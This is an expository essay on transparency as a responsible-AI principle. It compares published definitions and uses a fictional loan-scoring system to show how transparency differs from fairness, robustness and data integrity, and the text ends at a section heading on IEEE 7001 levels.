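# Transparency as a Responsible-AI Principle and How It Is Assessed Before Deployment

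## What transparency means for an AI system

Transparency is the responsible-AI principle that people who use an AI system, check it or are affected by its decisions should receive the information about it that they need. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed existing AI ethics guidelines. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 sets (87%), more often than any other principle, according to Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) in *IEEE P7001*.

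That count is several years old. It predates both the public spread of chatbots and the EU's AI legislation, and it measures only how many organisations endorsed the principle. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines converged on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy) but differed on what each one meant, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to put it into practice. Anyone who wants to check a system for transparency before release therefore has to decide first what to check for.

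### Systems, models and the people around them

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024), an agreement among governments, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The model is the part of the system that works this out, usually a mathematical function that engineers have fitted to past data. In a bank that uses software to score loan applications, the model turns an applicant's income, debts and repayment history into an estimated chance of default. The system also includes the web form, the cut-off below which the software recommends refusal, the screen that the loan officer reads and the log of past decisions. Another bank could use the same model with a different cut-off and refuse different people, so an applicant would need more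 than a description of the model to know whether she is likely to be refused.

The OECD lists the stages of an AI system's life as planning and design, collecting data, building or adapting the model, testing, deployment (release for use), operation and monitoring, and retirement. Teams often return to earlier stages. For example, a bank that retrains its scoring model on newer data has to check the new model before deploying it.

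The OECD defines a stakeholder as anyone involved in an AI system or affected by it, directly or indirectly. The loan system's stakeholders include the developer that built it (the "provider" in EU law), the deployer that put it to use (here the bank), the loan officer who reads the score, and the applicant. The applicant is an affected person because the system helps to decide about her, even if she never uses it. The auditor who examines the system, the investigator who looks into it after something goes wrong, and the regulator are less directly involved. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC group similar stakeholders differently in standard 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which lists AI providers, producers, customers, partners, subjects and relevant authorities.

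Developers and deployers know different things about an AI system. The developer may never meet the applicants a bank uses the system to assess, and the bank may never see the training data. *Information Flow*, by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes a commenter who sensibly suggests that developers are best placed to document what a model can and cannot do, and that deployers, once they have that information, are best placed to document the risks of a particular use. Another commenter quoted there argues that investors need disclosure too, because without it they are "essentially left to trust the marketing claims" of the companies they fund.

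### What it takes to assess a principle

An assessor judges transparency by comparing evidence against a stated requirement because, as Winfield and colleagues concede, transparency is not a single physical quantity like energy consumption. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the international standard on AI transparency numbered 12792, borrows vocabulary from product certification. A "specified requirement" is a stated need or expectation, and an "attestation" is a statement, based on a decision, that the requirements have been shown to be met.

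For the loan system, a requirement might be that every applicant learns, before submitting the form, that software will score the application. The evidence might be the form itself, a release record showing that the live site uses the same wording, and a trial in which applicants report afterwards what they understood. The judgement is the assessor's decision on whether this evidence shows that the requirement is met.

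It also matters who makes the judgement. In a first-party assessment, the organisation responsible for the system makes it and issues a declaration. In a third-party assessment, an independent body makes it and usually issues a certificate. ISO/IEC 12792 has no corresponding term for a second-party assessment, such as a bank checking its own supplier. The requirement and the evidence can be identical in every case, but assessors differ in whether they have something to lose by finding fault. Buyers of certified products also tend to forget the standard's caution that the assurance is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

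### Five definitions side by side

The word "transparency" is vague, so requirements for it are vague too, and a judgement of whether a system meets them can be no more definite. Five published definitions cover most of the word's meanings.

Under the OECD transparency principle, organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's life cycle should "provide meaningful information, appropriate to the context". This information has four purposes: to give people a general understanding of what AI systems can and cannot do; to let them know when they are dealing with one, including at work; "where feasible and useful", to let people affected by an output understand it; and to let people harmed by an output challenge it.

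ISO/IEC 12792 defines transparency twice, in different words. The introduction describes it as the property "that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". A few pages later, it means that "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders". Both passages cite the same clause of the older terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. It also describes a stronger form, "meaningful transparency", in which people have access to information suited to their role and knowledge and to the stage of the system's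 life. The wording may change because NIST is revising the framework, according to a notice on the web edition.

In its 2019 ethics guidelines, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication, as Winfield and colleagues report. Explainability is how far the reasons for an output can be put in a form its audience understands.

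Winfield and colleagues drafted a transparency standard for the engineering association IEEE, called P7001 in draft and now numbered 7001. They doubted that any ethical value could have a universally accepted definition, but they needed a workable one to set requirements. They define transparency as the "transfer of information from an autonomous system or its designers to ...", where the information must be honest, bear on the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and have a form and level of abstraction meaningful to the person receiving it.

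| Definition | Must the information arrive? | Must the recipient be able to use it? | Must it be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principle | Yes: actors "provide" it | Yes for affected people, where feasible and useful | Not stated |
| ISO/IEC 12792, citing 22989 | Yes in one wording, no in the other | Given as an aim | Not stated |
| NIST framework | No: it must be available | Only for "meaningful" transparency | Not stated |
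| EU expert group | Implied by communication | Implied by explainability | Not among the three elements |
| IEEE P7001 | Yes: a transfer | Yes | Yes |

An assessor needs different evidence to show that information was available than to show that people received it. If a bank describes its scoring on a page deep in its website, the assessor can confirm that the information is available by finding the page. To confirm that applicants received it, the assessor has to find out whether they saw it. The two checks take different amounts of work, and an organisation working to ISO/IEC 12792 could use the standard's text to justify either one.

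The definitions are closer on understanding than they look. They all require information to be presented in an understandable form, but don't require that the recipient actually understand it. This is more reasonable than requiring actual understanding, because a bank can test a notice on fifty applicants and still meet one who misreads it.

Truth gets the least attention in these definitions. Only the IEEE drafters include it, and they define "honest" information as neither false nor deceptive. The other bodies presumably take it for granted. Sebastião and Dias (2025), in *AI Transparency*, found the same gap when they analysed four policy texts: China's AI development plan of 2017, the OECD Recommendation, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the EU's AI Act. They had planned to code each passage as calling for "clear" information, which is reliable, or "fuzzy" information,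 which is unreliable or disclosed in name only. They dropped the category because it was too subjective, it overlapped with others, and the documents did not draw the distinction clearly enough to code.

An AI system is transparent when stakeholders receive relevant, honest and usable information about it. This definition takes the demanding reading at each point and gives assessors something they can work with. It is stricter than the definitions in most of the documents that organisations cite when they promise transparency.

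The definitions also differ in scope. Read strictly, the IEEE condition that information bear on causes would exclude the simplest disclosure, that one is talking to a machine. But the IEEE's requirements for the general public begin with that disclosure, so the IEEE cannot have meant the condition strictly. *Transparency and Explainability*, a course text from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, requires transparent AI to be both interpretable and justifiable, so that its makers can show that the process and the outcome are safe, fair and built on responsibly managed data. By that definition, a company that candidly described a reckless system would fall short of transparency. The other definitions seem more useful here because they allow the company to be described as both transparent and reckless.

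Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the model version, data and decisions that produced it. Suppose the bank refuses an application in March, retrains the model in April and receives a complaint in June. To answer the complaint, the bank has to know which version ran in March, what figures went in, and whether the loan officer overrode the recommendation. Without those records, the bank cannot give an honest explanation, even if it wants to. Traceability's place within transparency is less settled than that of the other elements. The EU expert group made it a part of transparency, but in 2024 the OECD moved its text on traceability to the principle of accountability, which it considered a better fit. Winfield and colleagues treat traceability as transparency about the past, which helps accident investigators as a flight data recorder does in aviation. Under any of these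 classifications, traceability preserves information that someone may later need to disclose.

In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues examined this disagreement more systematically. They rated seven documents, including the expert group's guidelines, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 22989, against 24 criteria. At least two team members analysed each document, and a larger group settled disputes. No two documents had fully compatible conceptions of transparency. They argue that this is partly because the documents mostly list measures and leave the concept to be inferred from them, when it would be better to define the concept first and derive the measures from it. This was a pilot study of a hand-picked set, and whether a document "distinctly" adopts a notion is a matter of judgement. Still, the result fits what the 2019 survey found across a much larger set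 of guidelines.

### Who tells what to whom

For all that, the definitions have a common skeleton. Each describes a relation in which someone tells something to someone, at some time, for some purpose. Two filled-in versions for the loan system show how much the filling matters:

- The developer tells the bank, before purchase, how often the model errs on applicants with short credit histories, so that the bank can decide whether the model suits its customers.
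- The bank tells the applicant, along with the refusal, which factors counted most against her, so that she can correct a mistake or contest the decision.

Both are disclosures about the same system, and neither could stand in for the other.

Information about an AI system may come from the developer, the deployer or, under the IEEE definition, the system itself. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a care robot that explains why it did something when its owner asks.

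Transparency about an AI system can concern a single event, such as one refusal, or the process behind all refusals, a distinction that Sebastião and Dias take from Ananny and Crawford. The Alan Turing Institute divides explanations in a similar way and includes some unrelated to the model's mathematics, such as whom to contact for a human review. Transparency can also concern the organisation. ISO/IEC 12792 distinguishes organisational transparency, which is about how a company communicates its activities and decisions, from system transparency, but includes it where the company's processes affect the system.

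Transparency does not require disclosing everything. The OECD's commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, says that disclosure does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome and may also be trade secrets. ISO and IEC note that a dataset built by volunteers may have no funder to name, and that publishing what data labellers earned may invade their privacy.

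When information should be disclosed depends on what it is for. Telling people that they are dealing with a machine is useful at the start of a conversation but close to useless at the end. Error rates help a buyer before signing a contract, and event logs help an investigator after an accident. Most of the documents that Genovesi and colleagues compared cover development and operation. Only one, ISO/IEC 22989, explicitly states a transparency duty for the end of a system's life, when someone may want proof that the operator has deleted the data.

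When people call an AI system transparent, the detail they most often leave out is to whom. Like "the station is near", which depends on what the station is near to, the claim is neither true nor false until that detail is supplied. A loan system can be transparent to an auditor who has the code under a confidentiality agreement and opaque to an applicant who has only a one-sentence letter. These two judgments don't contradict each other, and averaging them would be meaningless.

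Information that satisfies an expert does not necessarily satisfy everyone else. An engineer who repairs a robot needs a deeper understanding than the person living with it, but Winfield and colleagues point out that this person may need explanations of behaviour that an engineer would not think to write down because it seems so obvious. The IEEE draft therefore names five groups of recipients (users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses) and sets separate levels of transparency for each.

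All seven documents in the comparison by Genovesi and colleagues make transparency depend on the audience, but they differ in which audiences they name. All of them include end users. Every document except ISO/IEC 22989 includes people who are affected without being users, even though that standard lists "AI subject" as a stakeholder role. Four of the seven explicitly include testing and auditing organisations. Only two, the AI Act and the German specification VDE SPEC 90012, give dedicated treatment to regulators and public authorities. An organisation that took its list of recipients from one of these documents could therefore prepare for release without preparing anything for its auditor.

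### Three cases

Definitions that sound alike can give different verdicts, and it takes awkward cases to show it.

Suppose the developer of the loan system hands over a complete technical file, with the code, training data, parameters and every test log, but all of it is in an internal notation that only the original team could follow, and that team has dispersed. The system does well under NIST's basic wording because the information is available. Stakeholders have also received the information, as the ISO/IEC wording requires, but whether the file meets that wording depends on whether unreadable information can count as relevant or appropriate. The file fails the IEEE definition, and it fails the OECD principle at least as that principle concerns affected people.

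Participants at a workshop that advised the drafters of 12792 met the same difficulty. The AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* reports that they proposed the information be both comprehensive and understandable, then noted that other definitions of transparency concern "full" disclosure that may not be meaningful to anyone. The file is best treated as raw material. An investigator could use it next year if an engineer wrote a key to the notation. Until then, its length is not evidence of transparency, because nobody has learned anything from it.

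In another case, the information is readable but reaches only one party. The bank gives its loan officers a clear notice that a model produced the score, how often it errs and when to distrust it, but gives the applicant nothing. She is probably one of the people "interacting with" the system, in NIST's phrase, because she typed her details into the web form, and NIST expressly includes people who do not know that they are interacting. But if the bank had scored its existing customers overnight to decide whose credit limit to cut, the phrase would not cover them, because they would not have interacted with the system at all.

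The OECD principle covers both the loan officer and the applicant because it refers to those affected. The applicant fits awkwardly into the IEEE scheme. If the loan officer is the user, the applicant falls among the general public and bystanders. For that group, the requirements start with the system identifying itself and go on to warnings and information about the data it collects, which is much less than the reasons for a refusal. The Alan Turing Institute would have the bank tell the applicant how and why the officer reached a judgement with the model's help. The notice is still useful, since an officer who knows when to distrust the score may make better decisions. But the system is transparent only to the officer, and an assessor who accurately recorded "notice provided: yes" and nothing else would miss the lack of transparency to the applicant.

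The hardest case is a false report made in good faith and without neglect. A developer reports that its model misjudges 4% of applicants. The true figure is 9%, but the test understated it because some test cases had slipped into the training data, and nobody has noticed. The report is honest in the ordinary sense, but it fails under the IEEE gloss, which requires honest information to be neither false nor deceptive. The definitions based on whether information is available or received do not settle the case, because they do not require the information to be true.

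The workshop participants also argued over this when choosing between "faithful" and "truthful". They first preferred "faithful". In the online discussion afterwards, one contributor observed that "truthful" is the stricter standard, because it requires making the facts apparent and not just representing them in good faith, and suggested using both words.

The stricter reading is the right one for the recipient, because a bank that relies on the 4% figure is as misled as if the developer had lied. But an assessor should evaluate sincerity and accuracy separately, since they need different evidence. Records of who ran the test and how they reported it can show that the developer was sincere, but not that the number is right. Checking the number requires someone to run the test again, preferably on data that the developer never held. And since no developer can promise that a document contains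 no undetected error, a requirement for honest information has to include a way to correct the document and to reach the people who relied on the old version.

### What people are owed and what transparency is for

People value transparency for two reasons, and arguments about it go wrong when the parties hold different ones without noticing.

One reason for transparency is that people are owed the information. Under Britain's Principles of Robotics, which Winfield and colleagues quote, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. Such deception is wrong whatever its consequences. Similarly, when someone uses a procedure to decide something important in the loan applicant's life, it is natural to think she is entitled to know, even if knowing changes nothing about the loan.

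The other reason transparency matters is what it helps bring about. Almost all the reasons Winfield and colleagues list are of this kind: somebody has to find out how and why systems go wrong, users need to understand them, and accountability is impossible without adequate transparency. NIST likewise says transparency is often necessary for redress when outputs are wrong or harmful.

The test of a notice depends on the reason for giving it. If the bank owes the applicant a notice, it meets its duty by delivering one that she can use, and a study showing that few applicants act on such notices is no excuse to stop. If the notice is meant to reduce wrongful refusals, the same study is a serious objection, and the bank should look for something that works better. ISO/IEC 12792 allows an organisation to weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure, and the OECD commentary calls for disclosure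 in proportion to the importance of the interaction. This weighing fits better when transparency is a means to an end than when it is owed to someone, because inconvenience does not usually cancel an obligation.

Increasing trust is a popular but somewhat questionable purpose for transparency. The OECD hopes, in its commentary, that public discussion of AI will "increase acceptance and trust", and NIST writes that transparency increases confidence in the system. It may if the system is good. But if a bank's loan model errs twice as often as the bank supposed, honest information should lower the bank's confidence, and a disclosure that raised it would have failed. Winfield and colleagues write, more accurately, that transparency "calibrates" confidence. An assessor who measures success by how much users trust the system afterwards would rate a false but reassuring disclosure highly.

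## How transparency differs from fairness, robustness and data integrity

A bank that reports the faults of its loan model is being transparent, but the model still has those faults. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's risk framework, states that a transparent system is "not necessarily" accurate, secure or fair, although it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is any of these things.

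Responsible-AI frameworks list transparency beside fairness, robustness and data integrity, so people can easily take good results on one as evidence of another. Fairness means that a system does not treat people or groups differently without justification, as judged by a stated measure. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when inputs or conditions change or when someone attacks it. Data integrity means that the data are accurate, complete and free from corruption or unauthorized changes.

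| Property | Question | What an assessor examines | One measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does the system treat people or groups differently without justification? | Decisions about people | Gap in true positive rates between groups |
| Robustness | Does performance hold up when inputs or conditions change? | Behaviour under change | Loss of accuracy on perturbed inputs |
| Data integrity | Are the data correct and unaltered? | Records | Error rate found by validation and lineage checks |
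| Transparency | Do stakeholders receive relevant, honest and usable information? | What people receive | No comparable single number |

The standards bodies make similar distinctions. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023), a quality model for AI systems, places robustness under reliability and transparency under usability, and leaves data quality to other standards. Fairness has no entry of its own and appears only in a note on reducing risks to society, in a list that also includes transparency, so the separation isn't complete. The standard defines transparency as the degree to which appropriate information is "communicated to relevant stakeholders", which gives an organisation less room than ISO/IEC 12792 does to publish information that nobody sees. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European draft of a second edition, keeps this definition. According to the summary in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, transparency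 also stays in the same category, which is renamed "interaction capability".

### One loan system, measured three ways

Suppose a bank tests a loan-screening system on 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group, 600 would repay a loan and 400 would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, system approves | 480 | 360 |
| Would repay, system refuses | 120 | 240 |
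| Would not repay, system approves | 60 | 60 |
| Would not repay, system refuses | 340 | 340 |

The system is correct for 820 people in group A and 700 in group B, or 1,520 of the 2,000, so its accuracy is 76%.

The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay whom the system approves. It is 480/600, or 80%, in group A and 360/600, or 60%, in group B. The gap is 20 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that a system offers "equal opportunity" when these rates are equal:

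Pr(approve | would repay, group A) = Pr(approve | would repay, group B)

The loan system fails this test. It refuses 40% of the creditworthy applicants in group B, twice the rate in group A.

Whether a system counts as fair depends on the measure, so a claim of fairness means little unless it names the measure used. Equalized odds, a stricter measure from the same paper, also requires the groups to have equal false positive rates. The loan system meets this added requirement because it wrongly approves 60 of 400 non-payers, or 15%, in each group. Demographic parity, an older measure, requires equal approval rates whether or not people would repay. The system fails this test because it approves 54% of group A and 42% of group B. The bank could equalise the rates by approving 120 more people in group B who will not repay, while still rejecting the 240 creditworthy people in that group. Hardt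 and colleagues objected to demographic parity partly because it permits this.

The bank would also struggle to see the problem in its own records. Among approved applicants, 89% in group A and 86% in group B repay, which looks nearly equal. Creditworthy applicants it refuses leave no repayment record with the bank, so their number is known here only because the example is fictional. A real bank has to estimate it, for instance from how those people repay other lenders, or by lending to a small random sample of applicants the system would refuse.

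Robustness concerns how the same system behaves when circumstances change. ISO defines it as maintaining correctness "under any circumstances", including invalid and adversarial inputs. No test covers every circumstance, so an assessor chooses a perturbation (a deliberate change to the inputs) and measures how far accuracy falls. In this case, the assessor changes each applicant's stated income by a random amount too small to affect whether anyone repays, and runs the system again.

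Accuracy falls from 76% to 61%, so the system now gets 1,220 applicants right, 300 fewer than before. At least 300 recommendations must have changed, and probably more, since some changes will have corrected wrong recommendations. A bank that approved everybody would be right 60% of the time, so small errors in the income field remove nearly all the benefit of using the model.

The result depends on how the data is perturbed. Random changes imitate typing mistakes and rounding. *AIVT 2.0 Features*, from the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body that publishes software for testing AI, describes a toolkit that instead perturbs tables of data with an attack algorithm. This is closer to a dishonest applicant than to a careless one, and most systems would presumably do worse on it. The toolkit sensibly reports accuracy on both the original and the perturbed data. Without the original figure,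 a system that refused everyone would look robust and fair, because changes to income would not reduce its accuracy and its true positive rates would all be zero, and therefore equal.

The developer built the model from the records of 20,000 past customers, with personal details in one table and repayment histories in another. The join, the step that matches rows across the two tables, was faulty and gave 300 customers (1.5%) another person's history.

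A validation check compares each record with a rule, such as that an age must be present or that an income cannot be negative. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for the British public sector, gives an example in which 95% of records pass all such checks. But all 300 faulty loan records could pass, because each contains another person's repayment history, which looks plausible. Finding them requires a lineage check, which traces a record back to its source. The assessor looks up each customer number in the original repayment table and compares that entry with the one in the joined table. Checking only a sample is risky at this error rate, because 100 records chosen at random have about a 22% chance of including none of the 300.

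Data integrity doesn't guarantee fairness. If the bank's loan officers treated group B harshly for years, an accurate record of their decisions still has perfect integrity, but a model fitted to it may repeat the pattern. A dataset may also be free of errors and yet include very few people from group B.

### Why transparency has no comparable number

The measures of fairness, robustness and data integrity each count something with an obvious total: applicants who would repay, test cases, or records. Transparency has no such total. Suppose the bank lists fifty facts about its system and discloses forty-nine. If the missing fact is that the system refuses creditworthy people in group B twice as often as those in group A, the regulator has 98% of the listed facts but much less than 98% of what she needs. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her may need only three of the fifty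 facts, while an engineer investigating a failure may need something that isn't on the list.

An assessor also cannot add up relevance, honesty and usability, because doing well on two of them does not make up for failing the third. If a relevant notice gives a false error rate, writing it clearly makes matters worse, because more people will believe the false figure.

Current testing tools reflect this difference. The AI Verify Foundation's technical tests cover fairness, explainability and robustness, while its toolkit uses checklists with 85 criteria to track all eleven of its principles, including transparency. Boban gives an example of a fairness calculation in which a model has a false negative rate of 5% for one group and 9% for another. For transparency, the framework has assessors verify traceability records, audit trails and documents such as model cards, which describe a model's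 uses, test results and limits. A company could report the percentage of checklist items it has completed, but the items differ too much in importance for that percentage to be very useful.

This is a difference of degree. Fairness and robustness tests also require someone to choose a measure or a perturbation, and different choices give different figures. Parts of transparency are also measurable. The bank could ask fifty applicants it had turned down to name the main reason for the decision, and find that 38 of them could. That would be a good measure of how well one letter works for one audience, but it would not show whether the auditor received the test logs.

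### Open about failure, silent about success

Suppose the bank discloses everything in the example to the people who need it. On the application form, it explains, in wording it has tested on applicants, that software will score the application and that the software refuses 40% of creditworthy people in group B and 20% in group A. It tells loan officers that small differences in stated income can change the recommendation, and that they should check the figure against payslips. It gives the regulator the full table of decisions, the perturbation test results and a list of the 300 faulty records.

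This system is transparent because the information disclosed about it is relevant and true, and the people who receive it can use it. The system is also unfair by the equal-opportunity measure, fragile, and built from partly wrong data. The disclosure should count only toward transparency, because the system still refuses loans to 240 creditworthy people in group B.

A second bank has the opposite problem. Its system does well on fairness, robustness and data integrity but is not transparent at all. It approves 480 of the 600 creditworthy applicants in each group and wrongly approves 60 others in each, which makes it 82% accurate. The same small changes to income lower its accuracy only to 81%. A full lineage check on 20,000 training records finds no mismatch. The bank tells nobody any of this. Applicants don't know that software scores them, and the refusal letter is one sentence long. Loan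 officers see a recommendation without an error rate, and the regulator doesn't know the system exists.

The second bank's silence does harm. Its system still refuses 240 creditworthy applicants, 120 in each group. One of them may have mistyped her income, and she would probably notice the mistake if the letter gave the figure the bank used. If the first bank disclosed nothing either, outsiders couldn't tell that the second bank's system was better, because both banks would send the same sort of letter. NIST considers both accurate but opaque systems and transparent but inaccurate systems undesirable.

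### How the properties depend on one another

Transparency is most useful to the other properties because it helps people detect problems. Anyone with the table of decisions can calculate the 20-point gap in a minute, without access to the model, because the measure that Hardt and colleagues proposed depends only on the decisions, the outcomes and each person's group. They call such measures "oblivious" and note that often no other analysis is possible, because the workings of a score and its training data are not public.

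They also proved that oblivious measures can't always distinguish between situations with different underlying causes, even ones people might judge differently, because those situations can produce identical statistics. Group B might fare worse because the model relies on a feature that has little to do with repayment, or because it lacks a feature that would identify the group's reliable borrowers. A regulator who wants to know which explanation is right, and whether the difference is justified, needs to know the model's inputs as well as its outputs.

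The bank has to change some decisions to close the gap in true positive rates, because detecting the gap doesn't close it. Hardt and colleagues describe how to change them by adjusting a finished system's outputs without retraining it. In a crude version, the bank approves a random half of the 580 people in group B whom the system refuses. On average, this adds 120 people who would repay and 170 who would not. The true positive rates are then equal at 80%, but the bank makes 230 bad loans in group B instead of 60, and overall accuracy falls to 73.5%. Alternatively, the bank could withdraw a random quarter of its approvals in group A, which would equalise the rates at 60% and lower accuracy to about 71%.

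If the bank can use the underlying score and not just the yes-or-no recommendation, it can set a different cut-off for each group, which will usually reduce accuracy less than a lottery would. It could also gather better information about applicants in group B. Under any of these options, someone at the bank has to accept a drawback. Publishing the gap may put pressure on that person, but finding out how often this works requires evidence beyond the definitions.

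Transparency also depends on data integrity, because a disclosure can be no more accurate than the records behind it. Suppose the faulty join also affected the test data and attached defaulters' histories to 60 creditworthy people in group B whom the system had refused. The test would then count only 540 creditworthy people in group B, of whom the system approved 360. Even if everyone involved were sincere, the bank would report a true positive rate of 67% and a gap of 13 points, when the real gap is 20. It would also report 79% accuracy instead of 76%, because it would count the 60 wrong refusals as correct.

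The same thing can happen to one person. If the join runs on live applications, the bank may tell an applicant that it refused her because of two missed payments that were somebody else's. The letter correctly describes how the system reached its recommendation but is wrong about her. Disclosure may help repair the data here, since she is the person most likely to spot the mistake and many credit errors would be hard to find any other way.

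A lack of robustness makes disclosures unreliable in a different way. The figure of 76% is true of the test data the bank collected. If real applicants round their incomes more than the people in the test did, the figure will mislead anyone who relies on it, so an honest report has to state the test conditions. Fragility also gives the bank a reason to limit who receives some information. Knowing that small changes in income can change the result helps loan officers check applications, but it would also show dishonest applicants how to get approved. AI Verify, the Singapore testing framework that the toolkit supports, addresses this problem by limiting disclosure where it would compromise safety or the system's integrity.

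Data provenance, the record of where data came from and how they were changed, is relevant to both data integrity and transparency, and often leads people to confuse them. AI Verify, which has separate checks for each principle, covers provenance under both data governance and transparency. For data governance, the organisation keeps a provenance record so that it can judge the quality of its data. For transparency, it shows that it has told stakeholders about the origin and history of the training data, among other things.

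For the loan system, the record might name the two tables, the date of the join, the script version and the customer number used to link the rows. Someone checking data integrity can use this record to repeat the join and will find the 300 mismatches. A transparency reviewer checks whether the bank and the regulator received the record and could understand it.

Whether the data are sound and whether the bank is informed about them are separate questions. If the record of the join stays in the developer's files, engineers there can use it to tell whether the data are sound, but the bank learns nothing. If the developer sends the bank the record with the mismatches marked, the bank is well informed about unsound data. Boban rightly describes lineage documentation as "not a metric per se". Its existence doesn't show that the join was correct or that anyone outside the team has read about it,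 so an assessor who gives credit for both data integrity and transparency just because the file exists has checked neither.

### Does fairness include being told the reasons?

Many people would object to calling the second bank's system fair. They would say that a bank treats someone unfairly if it refuses her a loan and won't tell her why, whatever its statistics show. On this view, fairness includes giving reasons, so it can't be separated from transparency.

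The objection has official support. The EU's expert group gave fairness two dimensions, according to a summary, *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The substantive dimension covers non-discrimination and equal access to goods and services. The procedural dimension is people's ability to contest decisions and seek redress, which requires explainability and transparency. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a stronger argument from bioethics that explainability is a right wherever someone allocates medical resources. In a related criticism, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that a system is not necessarily fair just because it satisfies a chosen statistical criterion, and that judging fairness requires knowing the reasons for a decision and how much weight each one carried.

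In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) use three concepts from organisational psychology. Distributive justice concerns outcomes, procedural justice concerns whether the process is transparent, consistent and impartial, and interactional justice concerns adequate explanations and respectful treatment. They argue that statistical measures do worst on explanation, respect and the right to contest, and conclude that a fair system must both pass formal checks and seem fair to the people it judges. Their framework is still theoretical, and the interviews and experiments meant to test it have not yet been done.

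The objection fails for fair outcomes. The second bank approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in each group, and would still do so if it sent everyone a full explanation. Better or worse letters would not change the first bank's 20-point gap either. An explanation can lead someone to change a decision, but the gap closes because the decision changed.

Fair procedure is harder to separate from transparency, because it covers both how the bank decides and what it tells people. Naudts and Vedder (2025), in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, start from the idea that a fair procedure is not arbitrary. They consider three meanings of "arbitrary": people cannot predict the decision, no prior rule constrains it, or it has no rational justification. A bank can follow prior rules and have good reasons for them without telling anyone. It can also apply the same rules to everyone over time, which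 *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, treats as a core part of procedural justice. But an applicant can't predict a decision if she knows nothing about the rules, so a secret procedure is arbitrary in the first sense, however carefully the bank follows it.

A system can also produce fair outcomes through an unfair procedure. The lottery that closes the first bank's gap equalises the true positive rates, but two people in group B with identical finances could get opposite decisions by chance, which most people would call arbitrary.

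Naudts and Vedder explain well why transparency seems to belong to fairness. Transparency and the ability to contest a decision let people check whether the decision-maker followed the procedure and considered the relevant facts. Both safeguard fair conduct, but a decision can be fair without them, just as an audit helps shareholders trust a company's accounts but the accounts can be correct without one.

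This answers only part of the objection. The bank may owe the applicant its reasons and a chance to reply, apart from their use in catching mistakes. If so, the second bank's procedure is partly unfair, and the one-sentence letter is both unfair and insufficiently transparent. Fairness and transparency overlap here, but each also covers many cases that the other doesn't. An investor or a maintenance engineer may need information about the system without having any complaint about how it treated them. And an applicant who knows exactly why the bank refused her still lacks a fair procedure if nobody there can reopen her case.

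Keeping transparency separate from fairness also matters in practice, because explanations change how fair a decision seems. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which explanations significantly narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says researchers have found repeatedly, in legal, medical and economic settings, that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they believe the process was fair. Neither result means that the decisions themselves became fairer. Lindermayr and colleagues hypothesise, but have not yet tested, that people judge fairness mainly by their own picture of how a system works, which may be incomplete or wrong.

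The first bank could therefore send courteous, well-written letters and find that more people in group B felt fairly treated, while its system still refused 40% of those who would repay. An assessor who counted the letters as evidence of fair outcomes would reward the bank for making the gap easier to accept. It is safer to record outcomes, the conduct of the procedure and what the bank told applicants as separate findings. A missing explanation can then count against both procedural fairness and transparency, as long as the assessor notes that it is a single failure and that fixing it won't change the approval rates.

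## Setting transparency requirements and measuring them in levels

"The loan system shall be transparent" is too vague for developers to build or assessors to check. Early in the design, the bank has to replace it with requirements that specify who should get what information. Winfield and colleagues point out that no system is automatically transparent, so designers must build transparency in. For example, the software can log the reasons for every refusal only if the logging function is in place before the first one.

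### From a principle to a requirement

Before writing any documents, the bank lists its stakeholders and asks what each of them must be able to do. Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters of the IEEE standard sometimes struggled to foresee what people might want transparency for, and that without a purpose they found it hard to decide what to require or how to measure compliance. The bank can tell when it has met the requirement "A refused applicant must be able to spot a wrong figure and get a person to look again", whereas "Applicants must understand the system" doesn't specify how much understanding is enough.

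That purpose determines most of the information items. The applicant needs the figures the bank used, the factors that counted most against her and the name of an office that can reopen the case, but not the model's code. The bank then sets a level, which is how demanding the disclosure has to be. Giving reasons for her own refusal takes more work than publishing a general web page about credit scoring, but it helps her more.

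The bank should name the evidence at the same time, because a requirement that nobody knows how to check tends to get a generous reading later. Written out in full, the requirement might be:

- With every refusal, the applicant receives the factors that counted most against her, the figures behind them and a contact for human review.
- In a trial with 50 applicants, at least 45 can name the main factor.

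Before release, an assessor compares the system with the requirement and records any gap, so if a letter falls short, the bank will know by how much.

### The levels of IEEE 7001

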